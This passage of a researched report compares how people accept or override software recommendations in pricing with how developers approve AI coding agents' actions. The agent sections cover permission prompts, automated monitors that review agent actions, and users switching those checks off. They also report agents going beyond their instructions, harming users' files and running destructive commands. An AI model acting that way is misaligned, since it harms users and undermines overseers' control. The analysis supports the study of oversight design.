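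These experiments are the best evidence from pricing that heavy friction stops good overrides along with bad ones. They also suggest that a firm could block or question only the overrides likely to lose money, which Zalando could predict fairly well, and let the others through.

Two weeks is a short time to judge profit in fashion, though. Zalando's managers could only lower prices, so blocking their changes left more clothes unsold, and the company may have had to discount those clothes more heavily later.

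Zalando also had people approve the overrides, in batches that could contain thousands of products. The approvers checked whether the overall discount level suited the country, not whether each price made sense. A record that a second person approved an override is therefore weak evidence that anyone examined it.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, found similarly mixed results at a car-parts retailer. Overrides reduced profitability overall, but merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. The decisions were about which products to stop stocking, so the experiment didn't measure how much a recommended price influences the price people set. The results suggest that people may have the most to add when a product has little sales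 history.

### Zara's managers and their old rule

Managers may reject many recommendations even when they can see one for every price. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied clearance sales at the clothing chain Zara. Each week, software recommended a price for each category of clothing, and each country's manager made the final decision. A pilot had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, but in the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted only 61% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% where franchisees did.

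Like doctors who have a usual number of tablets in mind, the managers already had a rule, which was to cut a price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The software was designed to maximize revenue, even if some clothes went unsold. Its median recommendation was no further price cut that week, while the median manager's decision was a 20% cut.

The effect of workload was mixed. For each additional price category in a product group, franchise managers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to override the recommendation, but managers of Zara's own shops were 2.6 points more likely to. The franchise result is what one would expect if accepting the recommendation saves work.

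Zara's rules may explain this, because once two categories had the same price, they had to stay together for the rest of the sale. An override that merged them took some effort but left one less decision to make every week afterwards, so it could mean less work over the season than the option that was quickest that day.

Zara later changed what managers saw without making overrides harder. In 2011 it began to display a score for clearance revenue, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own score from the year before, and acceptance in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 points relative to the other countries.

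If that effect is real, it resembles the success of the comparison emails in the antibiotic trial. But Zara made the change everywhere at once, and franchise managers, who started lower, may have been catching up anyway. Among franchise managers, the quarter who had accepted the fewest recommendations gained 15.3 points and the quarter who had accepted the most lost 4.7. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because unusually high or low scores tend to move towards the average.

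### A $20 price change

Suppose a hotel charges $200 for a room and its software recommends $20 more. Applying the Californian opioid trial's simple estimate of 0.19 to the hotel, and comparing it with a system that accepts every recommendation automatically, gives these average increases:

- With a pull of 0.19: 0.19 × $20 = $3.80
- With full automatic acceptance: 1 × $20 = $20

Over 1,000 bookings, the difference is $16,200, if the higher price does not put anyone off.

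The hotel data give a third figure. When a recommendation had moved by at least 10%, managers changed the price on a given day in about 14% of cases. Across all their price changes, they passed on about 97% of the change in the recommendation. The average increase on one day would therefore be about

0.14 × 0.97 × $20 ≈ $2.70

This looks like a pull of 0.14, close to the clinical figure, but it comes from about one price in seven rising by nearly the full $20 while the others stay the same. A doctor has to prescribe some number of tablets, while a hotel manager can ignore the pricing screen for a month. The daily chance of a change ranged from 2% to 66% across hotels, which would give average increases from about 35 cents to $13.

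The clinical trial is evidence that a default number on the screen can change what people choose even when they are free to replace it. It can't show how large the effect would be for prices, because that probably depends on how firm a view people already have. The effect of defaults was much larger for taxi tips than for opioid prescriptions.

Hotel managers who typed their own price moved it by about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation, but this figure probably overstates the software's influence. If a concert comes to town, the software and the manager may both raise the price, even if the manager never looks at the recommendation. The opioid researchers avoided most of this problem by changing the default at random.

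### When competitors see the same preset

Unlike a tablet count, a price also affects other sellers. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 966 people worked in pairs as competing sellers. Each person designed a rule that would set prices between 2 and 10, and the seller with the lower price made the sale.

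| What the screen offered | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Blank rule | 3.43 |
| Blank rule and a warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| Warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| Warning, advice to match the rival from a starting price of 10, and a button that filled in the rule | 5.28 |

Participants had to click the button, so it is not a true default. Those who saw the button also got more specific advice than those who saw only the warning, so the experiment can't show how much the button itself contributed.

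The menu changed what people chose much more than it changed the price. About three-quarters of the rules in that group were of the three types it offered, but prices were not significantly higher than with the warning alone. One of the three rules undercut the rival, which helped cancel the effect of the gentler ones. The 10-tablet default in Pennsylvania likewise changed what doctors chose without changing the average.

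Hillenbrand and colleagues also ran the rules people wrote in the first round against opponents who had started from a blank rule. The group with the button raised the market price by only 0.63, compared with 1.85 in the main experiment. A preset may therefore have a much larger effect when competitors use the same software, and no hospital study could measure this difference. The participants were not professional sellers, so the amounts are a poor guide to real markets.

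The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, concerns a related design feature. According to Hillenbrand and colleagues, the department alleged that the software had a "governor" that used the revenue-maximising rent when it rose but a lagged average when it fell. Rents would then rise quickly and fall slowly if landlords followed the software. The proposed settlement of November 2025 would let RealPage keep the feature if it treats rises and falls the same way and users can adjust it. A settlement does not prove the allegation, and even if the software had a governor, that would not show how often landlords accepted the recommended rents.

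### Which predictions have pricing evidence

| Prediction | Closest evidence from pricing | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| A preset moves the average by part of its own change | Hotel prices | Weak, because nobody varied the recommendation at random |
| Users take the quickest way through | Hotels and Zara | Moderate for hotels, mixed for Zara |
| A compulsory reason that nobody reads changes little | None | Untested |
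| A reason that superiors read raises acceptance | None | Untested |
| Heavy friction stops good overrides as well as bad ones | Zalando | Strong, from two randomised experiments |
| Acceptance rates do not show good judgement | Hotels and Zalando | Strong, and partly a matter of arithmetic |

Both untested predictions concern reason fields. Zara's own-shop managers, who set prices at headquarters among colleagues, accepted more recommendations than franchise managers did. But Zara required its own-shop managers to use the software, while franchisees could ignore it, so the difference is only weak evidence that visibility to colleagues matters.

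### What a software company could randomise

A pricing-software company with several hundred client hotels could test the reason field by randomly assigning each hotel to one of three versions: no reason field, a compulsory reason that nobody reads, or a compulsory reason that is copied to the manager's superior. Comparing the last two would isolate the effect of having someone read the reason, which the hospital trials never did.

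The software should record the price a manager types before it asks for the reason. If the manager then abandons the override, the company could choose at random between applying the typed price and the recommended one. Comparing the profits from the two prices would show whether the reason field had deterred good overrides or bad ones.

To measure how much a recommendation influences the manager's price, the company could randomly raise or lower the recommendation by a small amount, such as 2%, before showing it. A concert might still affect both the recommendation and the manager's price, but it could not explain why prices followed the random changes.

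Other hotels could join the test of automatic acceptance suggested earlier. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment with a related design. Some participants set prices themselves, some could adopt an algorithm and still override its advice, and some could adopt one only by letting it make every decision.

Hotels that compete with each other should get the same version, or a price change at one could affect bookings at another. Overrides also change the sales data the algorithm learns from, as CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of research by Maxime Cohen and colleagues, points out. If one algorithm learns from every hotel, a reason field at half of them could eventually change the recommendations at the others. The company would need to train a separate copy for each group or stop the algorithm from learning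 until the trial ended.

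## What do the findings predict for AI agents?

The hospital findings predict that people will approve almost everything an AI agent asks to do, including dangerous actions, if most of its requests are harmless. Evidence from 2026 supports this. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 97% of its permission prompts, and 86% of paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Evidence also supports the predictions that heavy friction stops some good actions and that approval rates are a poor measure of judgement. The predictions about preset amounts and compulsory reasons have not been tested.

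### What the user sees

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a website. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in manual mode reads project files without asking but pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. The developer approves or refuses each proposed action and may face another prompt seconds later.

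The command a user is asked to approve may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

A developer can also ask the agent to explore the project and propose a plan before editing any code. The developer can then approve the plan and leave the later actions to an automated check, approve it and review each edit by hand, or send it back with corrections.

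### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic published its approval figures in August 2026, along with a test of whether people read the prompts. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no damage. Anthropic then ran its automated check on the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

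| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing to the check, since they caught only 5% of the commands it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the falling attention that hospital researchers have struggled to isolate. But testers who approve without reading may get through more prompts, so they would make up more of the late group unless Anthropic randomised when the command appeared.

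Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to argue for automated review. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so real users probably catch more than 13.6%. The lack of risk explains the decline less well, because it was the same throughout the session.

The comparison also doesn't show how often either reviewer would refuse harmless commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the auto mode check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff.

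### Why 97% proves little

Most commands are safe, so most approvals are correct. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them.

OpenAI's Codex, a rival programming agent, has an Auto-review feature in which a separate AI agent decides whether to approve actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI staff report that this reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests in ordinary use. Its approval rate was higher than that of Claude Code's users, yet in the paper's tests it also blocked 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

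The prediction that approval rates do not show good judgement therefore holds for agents. The planted command is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, because it had a known right answer.

Many refusals may have little to do with danger either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they intervened in an agent's work. About two-thirds intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and a third because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

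### What independent studies found

Developers' survey answers support the prediction that people choose the quickest way to proceed. In Wu's survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote, 61% did so.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

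In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People tend to overstate their own care, so the practitioners may be less careful than they reported.

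Reviewers do better when dangerous requests are common and the prompt explains them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests involving email, documents and purchasing, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, while those whose prompt repeated the user's original restriction and spelled out the consequence approved 24.2%.

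The fuller prompt had costs. Approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3. Suppose a developer gets 1,000 prompts, one of which is unsafe. Applying these rates, the fuller prompt would have these effects:

- Unsafe actions stopped: 1 × (55.0% − 24.2%) ≈ 0.3
- Additional harmless actions refused: 999 × (91.7% − 85.8%) ≈ 59
- Additional time: 1,000 × 16.9 seconds ≈ 4.7 hours

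The rates are uncertain because only 20 volunteers tested each version, and they would probably change if unsafe requests were rare. But the calculations suggest using detailed prompts only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

### How users removed the prompts themselves

Many Claude Code users got rid of permission prompts instead of answering them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

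Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. On the second reading, about a quarter of all users had removed most of the protection:

0.495 × (5% + 43%) ≈ 24%

Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". Extra prompts can therefore reduce review if they drive people to switch the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let the agent act without asking. That count doesn't measure how risky the practice is, because nobody knows how many such sessions ended well.

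Some people who stop approving actions still supervise the agent in other ways. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at 9% of steps compared with 5%. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly going wrong, but it is too late once a command has deleted a database.

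### A default that decides who reviews

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In late October, it began extending that default to most Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, but organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy rules still start in manual mode.

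With this default, a second AI model judges each risky action for developers who change no settings. Previously, those developers judged each action themselves. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer alternative.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. People therefore see far fewer prompts, and those they do see follow repeated blocks. Whether people read these prompts more carefully is unknown. In the tester study, people caught only 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but they did not know that the check had flagged them.

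Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the figures cover only flagged sessions.

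The check also makes mistakes. An earlier version missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff had authorised. Anthropic calls auto mode an improvement for people who would otherwise bypass the prompts, but says it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Few reviewers are that careful after 50 prompts, so the case for the new default depends on how the check compares with the way people usually behave.

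Other makers have reduced prompts in different ways. By default, Codex could edit files only in the user's workspace and had no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It could work freely within those limits. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the limits. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode, but only three did with Auto-review. Auto-review was optional when OpenAI introduced it in April 2026.

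*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a more graded system for Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Operator asks the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Like the graded alerts at Partners, the system keeps its strictest controls for the most dangerous actions.

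### Good actions that get blocked

Automated checks also confirm that heavy friction stops some justified actions. An error rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but an agent may take many actions in a session. With 26 harmless actions, the chance of at least one wrong block would be

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%

The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work", but mistaken blocks alone would produce about the same share if Gusto's sessions averaged about 26 reviewed actions. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to tell whether the blocks were correct.

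Wrongly blocking an AI agent usually does less harm than wrongly blocking a doctor. When a warfarin order was blocked in Philadelphia, a busy doctor had to remember to phone, whereas an agent can try another route immediately. In OpenAI's illustration, the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals.

### Would fewer, larger decisions get more scrutiny?

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in attention. Users reject a plan and request changes to it with the same button, so many rejections may have been ordinary requests for edits. Users who ask for a plan also presumably want to review it, and they can judge a description of the work more easily than a shell command.

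*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which showing people fewer prompts did not help them block unrequested actions. People without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group had to decide on every action. In another, an AI model cleared eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten. The group with fewer prompts approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. However, the study took only about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether fewer prompts would help someone who usually gets hundreds.

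A third group set rules in advance. They could have banned whole categories of action, such as spending money, but they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions. Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable. Still, it suggests that people who choose to be asked will not necessarily refuse.

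Larger decisions can become routine too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before being added to a project. Approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change.

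Making an agent's work easier to inspect may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Asking the user to judge an agent's plan is still sensible, because the user knows best what they want. But approving the plan cannot replace a check on later actions, because an agent can follow a good plan and still run a destructive command along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do.

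### A compulsory reason for approving

A reason field on every prompt would probably fail. According to Anthropic, prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. The Riyadh doctors faced a similar burden and mostly chose stock phrases. Developers could type "needed for task" every time, have the agent write the reason, or bypass the prompts.

Requiring developers to give a reason that colleagues can read is more likely to reduce approvals if the software asks only before rare, dangerous actions. Developers would probably also drop some useful actions, because using another method may be easier than explaining a justified deletion.

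The wording of a required question could matter as much as the requirement to answer it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used AI for writing tasks. Some had to answer questions about the AI's plan before they could review its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Adding questions about what would happen if a step changed did not reduce it further, although users thought those questions were more useful.

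This suggests asking users "What will this command delete?" instead of "Why are you approving this?", because they have to understand the command to answer the first question. The experiment didn't test agents' actions or answers that colleagues would read, so both predictions about reason fields are still unresolved.

Claude Code already requires something similar when a user lifts a block by writing to the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a user who wants to let the agent overwrite a project's history must name the branch (the version of the project). But users can also approve a blocked action from a list, and the hospital findings suggest that many will prefer the list.

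A software company could adapt the randomised test suggested for hotels. For high-risk actions, each team would get one of three approval steps: a plain approval button, a question about the consequences, or the same question with the answer posted to the team. The company could plant harmless commands, like those in Anthropic's study, to test whether people caught more dangers. It would also need to count the good actions that people refused.

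### Agents that spend money or handle prices

None of these studies varied a preset spending limit, which would test the prediction about preset amounts.

Yan's experiment does include small purchases that nobody had requested:

| Purchase | Asked about every action | AI model cleared some | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% approved | 50% approved | 61% approved |
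| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% approved | 39% approved | 61% approved |

Some people may have liked the idea of insurance, so not every approval was a mistake. The money was also imaginary, and people might be more careful with their own money or less careful with an employer's.

At Adobe, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in auto mode. Engineers review the finished pull requests, according to Anthropic. The agents keep published prices accurate, but they are not described as choosing them. A wrong price in a large batch would still be easy to miss. Zalando's approvers, similarly, checked overall discount levels without judging each price. If Yu's results apply, the engineers will also comment less as they get used to the work. Adobe could occasionally plant a wrong price in a draft and see whether anyone corrects it before publication.
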